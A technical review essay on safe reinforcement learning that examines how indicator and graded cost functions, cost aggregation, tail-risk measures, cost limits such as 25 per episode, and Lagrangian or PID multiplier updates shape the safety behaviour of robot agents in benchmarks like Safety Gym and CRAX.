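In their test task, an agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They first tried the ordinary approach of subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each kind of lapse. They tried seven sizes for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent on every combination.

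All seven agents met the marker requirement when it was the only one, and many also did well at reaching the goal. Adding the lava requirement raised the number of combinations to 49, and only two of those produced an agent that met both requirements and still performed well. With all three requirements there were 343 combinations, and none worked.

That result supports constraints over fixed penalties, but not yet indicators. A designer who uses constraints has to pick limits instead of penalties, and with an arbitrary cost function a limit can be just as hard to guess. Roy and colleagues point to simulated robot experiments by Zhang and colleagues in 2020, who had to train an unconstrained agent to find the typical range of costs before they could choose a limit.

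Indicator costs avoid this step, because their total has a plain meaning. Let P be the probability that the unwanted behaviour is happening at a given step, and let Z = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ be the sum of the discount weights over the episode. If the cost is 1 whenever the behaviour happens and 0 otherwise, then

J_C = Z × P

so dividing the limit by Z turns it into a share of time. Without discounting, Z is just the number of steps. In a 1,000-step episode, a designer who will accept lava on 1% of steps sets the limit at 10, and by the same reasoning a limit of 25 allows 2.5%.

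With γ = 0.99 and a long episode, Z is about 100, so the limit that matches a 1% rate is 1. However, P then gives more weight to early steps than to late ones. Roy and colleagues avoid this uneven weighting by averaging the cost over all the steps in a batch and comparing that average directly with the designer's target rate.

A limit on the distance-based cost can't be interpreted this way. Suppose the limit is 10 over 1,000 steps, an average of 0.01 metres per step. With hazards of radius 0.2 metres, a robot would reach that limit by spending 5% of its time at the centre of a hazard, or 20% of its time 0.05 metres inside the edge. A designer would struggle to tell whether the limit was strict or lenient without running an agent.

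Indicators are also easy to reverse. The marker rule is meant to increase a behavior, whereas the lava rule is meant to reduce one. To reverse an indicator I, the designer can use 1 − I, which makes "not looking at the marker" an ordinary cost with a limit of 10%. Flipping the sign of a penalty to make it a bonus can have side effects when the agent can influence how long an episode lasts. Roy and colleagues note that bonuses may lead an agent to prolong the episode to collect more of them, while penalties may lead it to end the episode early.

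Even with clear limits, training can be difficult, because when a required behaviour takes a long time to discover, its multiplier can keep growing until the policy updates become huge and unstable. Roy and colleagues therefore rescale the multipliers so that they and the weight on the main task always sum to 1. They also require the agent to complete the main task at some minimum rate, because it could otherwise neglect the task while still trying to satisfy the other constraints. This success constraint also uses an indicator.

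They make a convincing case for a readable limit, but they note that it describes the agent's behaviour only if the algorithm finds a policy that satisfies the limit and the constraint restricts the agent. The limit also describes only the share of time the agent spends being unsafe. A limit of 1% allows 10 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000, which could be ten separate one-step mistakes or a single stay of 10 steps.

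### What an indicator leaves out

Indicators do not measure severity. A robot with one wheel over the line incurs the same cost per step as a robot parked in the middle of a hazard. The default vase rule in Safety Gym has the same weakness. A vase adds a cost of 1 at each step its speed is above the noise threshold, whether the robot nudged it gently or struck it hard. The hard strike may still have a higher total cost, but only because the vase slides for longer.

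Some newer benchmarks use costs that grow with the size of the violation. *CRAX* (2026) uses several forms, including a speed cost of w · max(0, v − τ), where v is the speed, τ is the threshold and w is a weight. If the threshold is 1 metre per second and w is 1, a robot moving at 1.1 incurs 0.1 per step and a robot moving at 2 incurs 1. An indicator cost would be 1 for both. An agent above the threshold can therefore reduce its cost by slowing down even if it doesn't get under the threshold, whereas an indicator cost would fall only once it complied. The height cost similarly grows with how far the robot's centre of mass rises above a maximum, which falls from 1.30 metres in the easiest version of the task to 1.00 in the hardest.

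*CRAX* goes further in a task called Pathway, in which a robot has to keep its feet out of hazards. Leaving aside a separate cost for falling over, the cost for one foot in one hazard is

c = β · max(0, 1 − D/R)²

where β is a weight and D is now the distance from the foot to the hazard's centre. Dividing by R measures the depth as a fraction of the radius, so the centre of any hazard costs β, whether the hazard is large or small. This fixes the problem of a bigger circle being automatically worse at its centre. Squaring makes shallow contact cheaper still. For the earlier example, with β = 1 and a speed of 0.02 metres per step, the formula gives about 6.7 for a central crossing and 0.42 for a path 0.15 metres from the centre. The central crossing is now about 16 times as costly, compared with 4.7 times under the plain distance-based cost and 1.5 times under the indicator.

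None of these curves is obviously right, and each depends on the designer's judgement of how much worse deep contact is than shallow contact. An indicator also involves a judgement, that the two are equally bad, but that one is easy to see. Where severity matters, one reasonable compromise is to have the environment report both signals and give each its own limit, so that the designer can separately cap the share of time spent in hazards and the average depth.

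### Does the size of the cost affect learning?

A graded cost might also be easier to learn from. The indicator jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard, and a neural network tends to blur such a jump, so a cost critic may predict too much cost just outside the edge and too little just inside it. *Adaptive Aggregation for Safety-Critical Control* (2023) makes this argument for a cost that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the agent approaches the unsafe region. It argues that approximation errors do less harm with this cost than with a cost of 0 or 1, because this cost is continuous. A parameter α sets the width of the rise, and setting α to zero makes the cost an indicator again. The distance-based hazard cost is also continuous at the edge, so the argument should apply to it too.

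He et al. provide some experimental evidence, although their costs begin outside the hazard. They trained two algorithms, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, with a cost for moving closer to the nearest hazard. PPO-Lagrangian adds the Lagrangian method to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In one version, the cost was the distance by which the robot had moved closer during the step. In another, it was 1 whenever the robot moved closer.

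PPO-Lagrangian ended up with almost no violations under both versions of the cost. It still earned a satisfactory reward with the graded version, but its reward collapsed with the 0-or-1 version. CPO reached zero violations and lost reward under both.

The PPO-Lagrangian agent did better with graded costs, but the grading may not be the reason, because the two versions also differ in the size of their costs. A robot that moves 0.02 metres closer to the nearest hazard incurs a cost of 0.02 under the graded version and 1 under the 0-or-1 version. The second cost is 50 times as large, and the agent trained on it may have done badly just for that reason. The 0-or-1 formula, as written, also gives a cost of 1 when the distance hasn't changed. A parked robot would therefore incur the maximum cost on every step, and the only way to incur none would be to keep moving away from the nearest hazard.

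The CPO result is less surprising, since CPO recalculates its weight on cost at each update and should be less sensitive to scale. He and colleagues aimed for zero violations, and a robot can hardly cross a room full of hazards without ever getting closer to one. CPO was therefore probably over its limit most of the time under either version, and many of its updates may have served only to reduce cost.

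A third version shows how a graded cost can go wrong. He and colleagues set the cost to the signed change in distance to the nearest hazard, so that moving closer added to the total and moving away subtracted from it. Neither algorithm reduced its violations to zero. The paper attributes this to negative costs, which make a limit of zero meaningless. Over an episode, the intermediate distances cancel, and the total cost is the starting distance to the nearest hazard minus the final distance. A robot could therefore drive through every hazard in the room and still finish with a total of zero or less, if it stopped at least as far from the nearest hazard as it started.

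## What is lost when costs are added into one number

The average episode cost combines many events in three stages. The environment merges the costs of different hazards into one cost per step, the program sums these step costs over each episode, and the algorithm averages the totals across episodes. At each stage, quite different behaviours can get the same score.

### One indicator for every kind of hazard

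Safety Gym reports a separate cost for each kind of unsafe element, but Ray and colleagues trained their agents on an aggregate indicator that is 1 if anything unsafe happened on a step and 0 otherwise. This combines all the safety requirements into one constraint with one limit.

Under this rule, simultaneous events count once. Suppose a robot in Goal2 takes 20 steps to cross a hazard. On the way it bumps into a vase, which slides for 5 steps and stops before the robot leaves the hazard. The crossing costs 20, the same as if the robot had missed the vase. On open floor, the bump would have cost 5. The cost signal therefore gives the agent no reason to be careful with vases while it is inside a hazard.

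The indicator also gives every kind of event the same weight. In the Button tasks, a step spent touching the wrong button has a cost of 1, and so does a step spent touching a gremlin. If the gremlin represents a pedestrian, few designers would want an agent to treat the two as equally bad.

Safety Gym can also return the sum of the separate costs. The sum counts the vase inside the hazard, but it makes the limit harder to interpret. With the indicator, the limit corresponds to a share of unsafe steps, whereas a summed cost of 25 could mean 25 steps with one violation each or far fewer steps with several. The sum can also count one mistake twice. Contact with a vase and movement of the vase are separate costs, so a robot pushing a vase would incur a cost of 2 per step.

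Safety-Gymnasium's method of combining costs is less clear, because its default 0-or-1 setting could apply to the total or only to each kind of cost. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes the cost in the navigation tasks as a sum of 0-or-1 signals. If so, touching a vase while inside a hazard gives a cost of 2.

*CRAX* mostly adds costs together. In its Goal and Push tasks, the cost is a sum over all hazards, so a robot standing where two hazards overlap incurs the cost of both. In Lift, a six-legged robot incurs a cost for each restricted foot that touches the floor. Pathway counts only the deepest foot in each hazard and then adds up the hazards, so two feet in the same hazard incur only the deeper foot's cost.

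A designer who thinks some events are worse than others can weight them. *Cost Function* gives an example that assigns a cost of 10 to a collision and 0.1 to each step near an obstacle, so one collision adds as much to the total as 100 steps spent nearby. With a limit of 25, an agent could collide twice per episode and still be 5 under the limit. Weighting means that events no longer all count equally, but the agent can still cause more of one kind of harm by causing less of another.

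The CMDP framework permits separate limits, which prevent this trade. A designer could allow a few wrong button presses but almost no collisions. However, separate limits make training harder. *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that several constraints can make Lagrangian training unstable. An alternative, CRPO, considers one randomly chosen constraint at each update, which becomes inefficient as the number of constraints grows.

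Training on one summed cost can be reasonable, but each kind of cost is still worth reporting separately. Logging them during evaluation takes almost no extra work and would show whether an episode cost of 25 came from buttons or from gremlins.

### Many short visits or one long stay

Twenty separate one-step entries into a hazard also give the same episode cost as one stay of twenty steps. Which is worse depends on what the hazard represents. Twenty entries are much worse than one if the hazard is a live rail, since each entry could be fatal, but in a room with bad air, short visits may do no harm while the long stay may be dangerous.

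A metric from 2024, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), measures the long stays. Its designers compute it from the episodes an agent goes through during training:

1. For each episode, find the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost, and divide it by the length of the episode.
2. For each rollout, meaning the batch of episodes the agent collects between updates, keep the highest of these values.
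3. Average the results over all the rollouts in one part of training.

They report each third of training separately, and in their experiments they average only the highest 10% of the rollout values. In a 1,000-step episode, the 20-step stay gives 0.02 and the twenty separate entries give 0.001.

The designers tested five algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks and on Circle2D, a small task of their own in which the agent must go around a circular cost region to reach the best safe position. On the last of Circle2D's four levels, the algorithms CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate, 0.11. But in the final third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, so in its worst rollouts WCSAC was still spending about half an episode continuously in the cost region. The final policies ranked the other way, with CPO's averaging a cost of 8.28, above the limit of 5, and WCSAC's averaging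 0.01.

On Safety-Gymnasium's PointCircle1, EMCC reversed the ranking by cost rate. SAC-Lagrangian, which combines the Lagrangian method with an algorithm that reuses stored experience, had a cost rate of 0.33, while TRPO-Lagrangian, which learns only from fresh episodes, had 0.17. In the final third, SAC-Lagrangian's EMCC was 0.21 and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 0.58.

This second result is weaker than it looks, because the algorithms collected different numbers of episodes per rollout. TRPO-Lagrangian collected 20 on this task and SAC-Lagrangian collected 1, and the highest of 20 values tends to be larger than a single value. Suppose two agents behave identically, with a 400-step stay in 5% of their 1,000-step episodes and no cost in the rest. With one episode per rollout, half of the highest 10% of values are 0.4 and half are 0, so the EMCC is 0.2. With 20 episodes per rollout, about 64% of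 rollouts contain a long stay, so the EMCC is 0.4. The difference in episode counts can't explain the Circle2D result, because CPO collected ten episodes per rollout there and WCSAC collected one, yet CPO still had the lower score.

A low EMCC doesn't mean that an agent is safe. On Circle2D's second level, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC of the five algorithms in the final third, at 0.22, because it drove straight through the cost region on the shortest path. Its final policy had an average cost of 9.39 against a limit of 5. The designers advise reading EMCC together with the cost curve, which is sensible because EMCC measures the longest stay in the cost region but not the number of stays.

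EMCC doesn't seem to have become a standard measure. *CRAX* uses other measures for similar tasks, as do Tetteh and Fleming. Two studies of robot manipulation more simply report the number of violations and their duration separately. *Alpha* (2026), which deliberately introduces faults into robots controlled by language models, records two incidents lasting 602 steps in total in its most severe test of unreachable targets. *SafeManip* (2026) reports the average number of violating steps per episode alongside the violation counts. It also measures how many of a task's safety rules ever applied, since a robot that stalls early may look safe only because it never reached the situations those rules cover.

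Counting incidents would also remove the advantage of crossing a hazard quickly, since a fast crossing still counts as one incident. But this requires a rule for when an incident ends. *Alpha* merged contacts separated by short gaps and tried six limits on the gap, from 1 to 60 steps. The counts never changed, because each contact lasted for hundreds of steps. The limit would probably matter more for a robot that weaves along the edge of a hazard.

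Another option is to constrain the maximum cost at any step instead of the total over time. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* does this and proves a bound on the worst violation. This suits costs that measure severity, such as depth inside a hazard. With an indicator cost, the maximum is 1 for any episode with a violation, so the twenty entries and the 20-step stay would still have the same score.

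### Averaging over episodes

Averaging similarly hides rare bad episodes. In the earlier example, one policy had a cost of 25 in every episode, while another had a cost of 250 in one episode out of ten and 0 in the rest. Both average 25, so the Lagrangian method responds to them identically.

One alternative is to check each episode separately. MASA-Safe-RL's *Source code for masa.common.constraints.cmdp*, from the same toolkit as *Cost Function*, counts an episode as satisfied if its total cost is within the budget. With a budget of 25, the steady policy passes every time and the erratic one passes 90% of the time. The pass rate doesn't measure how far an episode goes over budget, so it would be the same if the erratic policy's tenth episode had a total cost of 26.

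Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes, so it reflects both how common and how severe the bad episodes are. At α = 0.1, CVaR is 25 for the steady policy and 250 for the erratic one. At α = 1, it is the ordinary average, which is 25 for both.

CVaR depends heavily on α. For the erratic policy, it falls from 250 at α = 0.1 to 50 at 0.5 and about 28 at 0.9. Researchers have often used the higher, milder values. The EMCC experiments ran worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), an algorithm that constrains CVaR, at 0.5. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) ran it on Safety Gym at 0.9 because that setting had given the best reward and cost in earlier experiments. The paper calls this version almost risk-neutral, which means it offers little protection against a disaster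 in one episode out of ten.

### Can an algorithm control the worst episodes?

Tetteh and Fleming measured cost in the worst 10% of episodes for five standard algorithms on Safety-Gymnasium. They trained each agent for a million steps with a cost limit of 25, then ran its final policy without exploration noise for 100 episodes, each with a new layout. They call a policy tail-safe if the average cost of its ten worst episodes is at most 25. The table gives their results on PointGoal1, averaged over three or four training runs.

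| Algorithm | Return | Average episode cost | Average cost of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Of the five algorithms, only CPO fits the paper's title. Its average cost is within the limit, but about 73% of that cost came from the worst tenth of its episodes. The other four exceeded the limit on average, so their average costs already show that they are unsafe. CPO also earned very little reward. The table is therefore good evidence that averages can hide bad episodes, but it doesn't include a policy that performs the task well, meets the average limit and fails only in the tail.

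On PointPush1, a policy trained with OQ-SAC, the paper's own algorithm, had an average cost of 20, while the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 204. Because costs are never negative, the worst tenth can average at most ten times the overall average. These runs reached that limit (the small excess is due to rounding), so almost all of the cost came from one episode in ten.

The paper then tested four kinds of stricter constraint on the navigation tasks. One pursued reward only in states that a critic predicted to be safe. Another showed the agent its remaining cost budget and penalised it once the budget ran out. A third raised the Lagrangian multiplier in response to the worst recent episodes. The last used a critic to predict a range of possible future costs and penalised the upper part of that range.

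On PointGoal1, stronger penalties pushed the return towards zero, yet the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130 and often rose. Hazards in this task don't move, so a robot that stayed at its starting point would almost certainly have a cost of zero in every episode. The agents lost the reward without learning even this trivial safe policy. The failure seems to be at least partly one of learning, since the training runs were short, a tenth of the length used for EMCC on Safety-Gymnasium.

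OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every training run on three of the four speed-limit tasks, but on none of the four navigation tasks. It penalises the upper part of the predicted costs and explores optimistically, trying actions that might bring high reward at low cost. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, it earned a return of 2,868 with no cost. SAC-Lagrangian earned 3,255, but its cost averaged 308 overall and 597 in the worst tenth.

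The tail penalty may not be the reason OQ-SAC was tail-safe. A version that penalised only the average predicted cost was also tail-safe in every run on the two tasks where Tetteh and Fleming tried it. So were some ordinary Lagrangian agents trained with a stricter limit, though with only one run each. A robot can satisfy a speed limit in every episode by running at a steady, slightly lower speed, but in a navigation task, each new layout may put hazards between the robot and its goal.

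Tetteh and Fleming similarly suggest that an algorithm can control costs in its worst episodes when episodes that are both safe and rewarding are common. On the navigation task PointButton1, only 7% of OQ-SAC's episodes were safe. They also varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1. With one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed near 27 while the cost in the worst tenth of episodes rose from 41 to 82 to 177. With sixteen, the return fell to 6.8 and that cost reached 397. The explanation is plausible, but the hazard test used only one training run per setting and no setting was tail-safe, so it doesn't show at what point control becomes possible.

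Some evidence suggests that constraining the tail also lowers the average. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) compared four settings, from the full average down to the worst 20% of predicted costs, and focusing on a smaller tail reduced the average cost during training. According to Tetteh and Fleming, however, its Safety-Gymnasium results give only average episode costs. The results therefore don't show whether the worst episodes improved.

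### The debate over the cost rate

The cost rate averages cost over the whole of training. Ray and colleagues call this choice "nonobvious and potentially controversial", and they defend it against two alternatives. Total cost grows with the length of training, so it isn't a fair way to compare a run of one million steps with a run of ten million. Counting only the excess over the limit ignores that equal sums of cost typically mean equal amounts of risk.

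An unstable run can have the same cost rate (total cost divided by total steps) as a steady one, though it is clearly less desirable. Suppose one run has a cost of 25 in every 1,000-step episode, while another has a cost of 0 per episode for half of training and 50 for the other half. Both have a cost rate of 0.025.

If equal sums of cost mean equal risk, both runs did the same damage. The better argument against oscillation is that it makes the final policy depend on when training stops. The steady run yields a policy within the limit whenever it stops, while the oscillating run has an even chance of yielding one at twice the limit.

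*CRAX* separates the two runs with a measure called cumulative violation. It takes the average episode cost at each point in training, keeps only the part above the limit d, averages that excess over the whole run and divides by d. The steady run scores 0. The oscillating run exceeds the limit by 25 half the time, so its average excess is 12.5 and it scores 0.5. But a run with no cost at all scores the same as the steady run at 25, which is what Ray and colleagues object to.

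The measure does show differences that final results don't. On the Humanoid Velocity task, all the constrained methods that *CRAX* compared finished within the limit, but all except FOCOPS exceeded it during training. P3O, which increases its penalty after violations, exceeded it on average by more than the full budget. Stooke and colleagues designed a PID-controlled multiplier to reduce oscillation, and PPO with this multiplier had less cumulative violation than ordinary PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either exceeded the limit.

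Cumulative violation still depends on averages over episodes, so the erratic policy that incurs a cost of 250 in one episode out of ten would score 0. *CRAX* also calculates it from evaluations of the policy at points during training, whereas Ray and colleagues argue that a measure of safety during training should count everything the agent did, including its exploration. They are surely right about robots that learn in the real world, where collisions during exploration are real.

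## How the cost limit shapes behaviour

The average episode cost, tail safety and cumulative violation all compare an agent's cost with the limit d, which someone has to choose. The choice also affects what the agent learns. If d is above zero, the constraint gives the agent a reason to bring its average cost down to d, but no reason to go any lower.

### Spending the budget

Suppose a robot meets the same four hazards in every episode and earns more reward the fewer extra steps it takes. Crossing any hazard adds a cost of 10, while going around them takes 40, 25, 10 and 5 extra steps. If the limit on average cost per episode is 25, the best policy always crosses the two hazards with the longest detours, for a cost of 20. It crosses the hazard with the 10-step detour in half of its episodes, which brings the average cost to 25, and it always goes around the last one. A policy that avoided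 all four hazards would be safer, but it would be a worse solution to the constrained problem because it would earn less reward.

The Lagrangian method aims for the same answer through its multiplier. At the optimum,

λ (J_C − d) = 0

so either the cost equals the limit or the multiplier is zero. In the example, the correct λ makes one unit of cost worth one step of the robot's time. At that price, the 5-step detour is worth taking, the 25-step and 40-step detours are not, and the 10-step detour breaks even. If the average cost drops below 25, λ falls and crossing hazards becomes cheaper again.

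Results from *CRAX*, a benchmark from Eindhoven University of Technology, suggest that trained agents incur about as much cost as the limit allows. On the easiest version of its Point Goal task, PPO, which ignores the cost, earned a reward of 36.6 with an average episode cost of 100.4. Five of the six algorithms that enforce a limit of 25 finished with costs between 24.8 and 25.2 and rewards between 33.2 and 37.2. The sixth barely reduced its cost. Another algorithm subtracted the cost from the reward with a fixed weight of 1 and ended with a cost of 10.2 and a reward of 27.1. A fixed penalty applies to every unit of cost, so it still trained this agent to avoid hazards after its cost fell below 25.

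Some agents use only part of the cost budget. In the same benchmark, SAC-Lagrangian averaged a cost of 5.4 on Point Goal but earned less reward than PPO-Lagrangian, which used most of the budget. The most likely explanation is imperfect training, since a constrained agent gains nothing from unused budget.

Ray and colleagues' saturation-point argument supports a cost limit of 25 only if the 25th unsafe step in an episode does no meaningful harm. That may be true if the unsafe area is rough ground, but it is hard to believe if people are standing there.

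### What a limit of 25 allows

Ray and colleagues supply the cost signal in Safety Gym and leave the cost limit to the system's designer. In their own experiments they used a limit of 25 for every robot and task, without explaining why. Their episodes last 1,000 steps, so with indicator costs this limit allows 2.5% of steps to be unsafe.

Other researchers have since treated 25 as the default limit. *SGPC* uses it for all eight of its main tasks, and *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) uses it for new versions of the Goal tasks that run on graphics processors.

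The same cost limit can be much looser or stricter in another benchmark. The table lists the limits that Gronauer set for Bullet-Safety-Gym and the share of steps that can be unsafe under each limit, assuming each unsafe step costs 1 and episodes run to full length.

| Task | Robot | Limit per episode | Episode length | Unsafe steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run, Circle | Ball | 25 | 250 | 10% |
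| Run, Circle | Car, Drone | 25 | 500 | 5% |
| Run, Circle | Ant | 25 | 1,000 | 2.5% |
| Reach | Ball | 10 | 250 | 4% |
| Reach | Car, Drone | 10 | 500 | 2% |
| Reach | Ant | 25 | 1,000 | 2.5% |
| Gather | All four | 0.2 | 250 to 1,000 | 0.02% to 0.08% |

In Run and Circle, the cost limit allows Ball a share of unsafe steps four times as large as Ant's. A fixed limit per episode makes sense if an episode represents one job, such as a delivery, and the designer cares about harm per job. For a robot that works continuously, the share of unsafe steps is more meaningful.

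If touching a bomb in Gather adds 1 to the cost, the limit of 0.2 allows one bomb every five episodes on average. Agents that Gronauer trained on reward alone had an average cost of about 0.5 to 1 per episode. A limit of 25 would therefore have no effect on Gather, because even these agents would satisfy it.

How strict a cost limit is depends on how much cost the agent would incur without it. In the results of Ji and colleagues, PPO had an average cost of about 45 on AntGoal1 and about 960 on HumanoidVelocity, so meeting a limit of 25 requires cutting cost by 45% on AntGoal1 and 97% on HumanoidVelocity. Yet the best algorithm within the limit kept 73% of PPO's reward on HumanoidVelocity and only 29% on AntGoal1. A humanoid can slow down and still collect reward for moving forward, whereas a four-legged robot among hazards has to learn to steer.

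### Discounted limits and limits per step

Many papers define the constraint with a discounted sum of costs instead of Safety Gym's plain sum. With γ = 0.99, the discount weights in a long episode add up to about 100, so a budget of 0.025 per step (25 over 1,000 steps) becomes a discounted budget of 2.5. If a designer applied a limit of 25 to the discounted sum, the agent could be unsafe on a quarter of its steps, ten times as many as under the usual limit.

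The conversion to 2.5 also works only for costs spread evenly over the episode. An agent that is unsafe for 25 steps in a row has a discounted cost of about 22 if these are the first steps of a 1,000-step episode, but about 0.001 if they are the last. A discounted limit of 2.5 would rule out the early mistake and have almost no effect on the late one, although both have an undiscounted cost of 25.

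Ji and colleagues and *CRAX* both define a discounted constraint, but their experiments compare undiscounted episode costs with a limit of 25. In *CRAX*, the discount still affects the cost critic, which uses γ = 0.99. The multiplier therefore responds to all the costs in an episode, while the critic attributes each cost mostly to actions in the hundred or so steps before it.

Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2024) state one cost limit in three ways in *Safe CoR*, a method that guides agents with demonstrations from two kinds of expert. For the Goal task, the limit is 0.025 per step. Their formal constraint divides this by 1 − γ to get 2.5, and their results table lists it as 25. For the Button task they use 0.02 per step, or 20 per episode, which is slightly stricter than the usual limit.

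Their cost signal may also differ from the standard one. One of their agents had an average cost of 24.9 but only 0.21 violations per episode, counting collisions and entries into hazards. With an indicator cost, each violation would have to last about 119 steps to produce that average. More likely, their cost function, which they took from an earlier paper, also assigns some cost to steps outside the hazards.

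*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a limit of 40 in a Safety Gym environment where each step in a hazard costs 1. In a standard 1,000-step episode, that would allow 4% of steps to be unsafe, compared with the usual 2.5%. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) uses a limit of 25 for all of its Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, including Reach with the Car robot, for which Gronauer set a limit of 10. An agent with a cost of 20 on that task would be within the 2025 paper's limit but at twice Gronauer's.

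### Why the cost swings around the limit

A toy model with invented numbers illustrates how the running sum behind λ makes the cost swing around the limit. The limit is 25, and each update has two steps:

1. The multiplier changes by 0.04 × (cost − 25), but it can't go below 0.
2. The policy responds, and its cost changes by −10 × (λ − 1). A multiplier of 1 holds the cost steady, a higher one lowers it and a lower one raises it.

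The cost starts at 45 and λ at 1. The middle column of the table gives the resulting costs. In the last column, the penalty also includes a term proportional to the current excess, 0.05 × (cost − 25), like the one Stooke and colleagues add.

| Updates | Cost with the running sum only | Cost with a proportional term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 45 |
| 2 | 24 | 17 |
| 4 | 5 | 18 |
| 6 | 14 | 26 |
| 8 | 34 | 27 |
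| 10 | 41 | 25 |

With only the running sum, the cost is back under the limit after two updates, but λ has reached 2.28, more than twice the value needed to hold the cost steady, so the cost keeps falling to about 5. By the seventh update λ has dropped to 0, so the agent learns from reward alone and its cost rises above 40. Adding the proportional term lowers the penalty as soon as the cost starts to fall, and the swings soon die out.

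Let x be the cost minus the limit, a the strength of the policy's response (10 here), η the multiplier's learning rate and K the weight on the proportional term. For small steps, and as long as the multiplier stays above zero, the model becomes

x″ + aK x′ + aη x = 0

where x′ is the rate of change of x and x″ is the rate of change of x′. This is the equation for a weight on a spring, with aK as the friction. Without the proportional term there is no friction, and the swings never die out. Real training is noisier, and the policy's response varies from one update to the next, but the cause of the oscillation is the same.

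Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe an even more abrupt version of the problem. For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian objective is linear in λ, so the exact best response is the largest permitted multiplier when the cost is over the limit and zero when it is under. Control engineers call this "bang-bang" behaviour. The usual small updates to λ soften it but delay the response. Yu and colleagues instead change the objective so that the exact response can lie between the two extremes, and they find it with a short numerical search at each update.

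Costs also oscillate in experiments on the benchmarks. Ji and colleagues sorted episode costs during training into bands around the limit. PPO-Lagrangian fell into the "Strongly Unsafe" and "Strongly Safe" bands more often than CPO, whose costs stayed closer to the middle. The swings were larger in navigation tasks, where the layout changes at random, than in speed-limit tasks. *CRAX* reports that when PPO-Lagrangian was trained on the same Ant speed-limit task in its own software and in Safety-Gymnasium, the cost oscillated around 25 in both, so a fault in one program can't be the cause.

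The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns the excess cost into a change in the multiplier λ, also affects how steady the costs are. Gronauer found that with TRPO-Lagrangian, costs oscillated more under Adam than under plain gradient descent. One likely reason is that Adam rescales each step by the size of recent ones. Under plain gradient descent, an excess of 1 moves λ a hundredth as far as an excess of 100, so the changes shrink as the cost approaches the limit. Adam's changes shrink much less, and its momentum can keep raising λ after the cost has come down.

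Adam isn't always the worse choice, since it reduced violations for primal-dual optimisation (PDO), another algorithm with a running multiplier. PDO still finished at 3.6 to 5.7 times the limit on three of the four Run tasks, where costs rise far above the limit early in training. Two algorithms with almost the same penalty rule can therefore need different optimisers, so differences found using only one optimiser may be due to that choice rather than to the algorithms.

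### Faster feedback and its tuning problem

The PID controller of Stooke and colleagues combines a proportional term, an integral term (the ordinary running sum) and a derivative term, which responds to a rising cost. Ji and colleagues found that PPO with this controller entered the "Strongly Unsafe" band less often than PPO-Lagrangian and earned similar rewards during training.

According to *CSPO* (2026), the method also divides the whole objective by 1 + λ, so that the weights on reward and cost sum to 1, much as in Roy and colleagues' rescaling. *CSPO* points out that the drawback of PID control is having more settings to tune.

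Researchers disagree about how serious this drawback is. Stooke and colleagues report that their method is robust to its settings. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* found the opposite when it varied the weight on the derivative term. On a task where a car pushes a box, the average cost was 35 with a weight of 1, 47 with 0.1, 35 with 0.01 and 121 with 0.001. These results follow no obvious pattern that would help someone choose a weight in advance. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID control with several constraints at once and found that only a narrow range of settings kept the costs fairly stable near their limits.

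The results in *CRAX* are closer to those of Stooke and colleagues. On Point Goal, changing the integral weight by a factor of 100 left the final cost between 24.4 and 25.1. The cost was also about 25 with proportional weights of 10 and 30, but it rose to 28.3 with a weight of 1. These runs had a single constraint and lasted 500 million steps, which gives the controller a long time to settle. *CRAX* didn't vary the derivative weight, which caused trouble in the ADRC experiments. PID control seems dependable with one constraint and plenty of training, but the evidence for it is weaker outside those conditions.

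Researchers still treat oscillation as an open problem. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses immediate feedback to compensate for the multiplier's delayed response, but in algorithms where a network sets a separate multiplier for each state. Because such a network generalises from one state to similar ones, it can wrongly penalise safe ground next to a hazard and make the agent take a wider detour than the cost rule requires.

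### A bonus for staying under the limit

Hazra and colleagues change the shape of the penalty instead. They object that many penalty methods do nothing until the agent breaks the limit, which makes the learning signal change abruptly at that point. Their algorithm, IP3O, adds a penalty that depends on x, the predicted cost minus the limit:

penalty = x, if x ≥ 0

penalty = α (exp(x/α) − 1), if x < 0

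A fixed weight η multiplies the penalty. When the cost is below the limit, the penalty is negative, so it acts as a bonus for safety. This bonus never exceeds α. With α = 0.5 and a limit of 25, it is about 0.43 at a cost of 24 and 0.49 at a cost of 23, so the agent gains little by going from 24 to 23. The bonus levels off by design, because one that kept growing could make the agent too cautious to reach its goal.

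The agent still has a budget under this rule, but it has a reason to stop slightly short of spending it all. If λ* is the correct Lagrange multiplier, the cost settles where the bonus for one less unit of cost equals the reward given up for it:

η exp(x/α) = λ*, so x = α ln(λ*/η)

With α = 0.5 and η ten times as large as λ*, the cost settles about 1.15 below the limit. This conflicts with the paper's first theorem, under which the penalised problem has the same solution as the constrained one whenever η is at least λ*. When η is larger than λ*, the bonus just below the limit outweighs the lost reward, so the penalised solution must lie inside the limit. The discrepancy is arguably a strength, because a small margin can absorb some of the oscillation.

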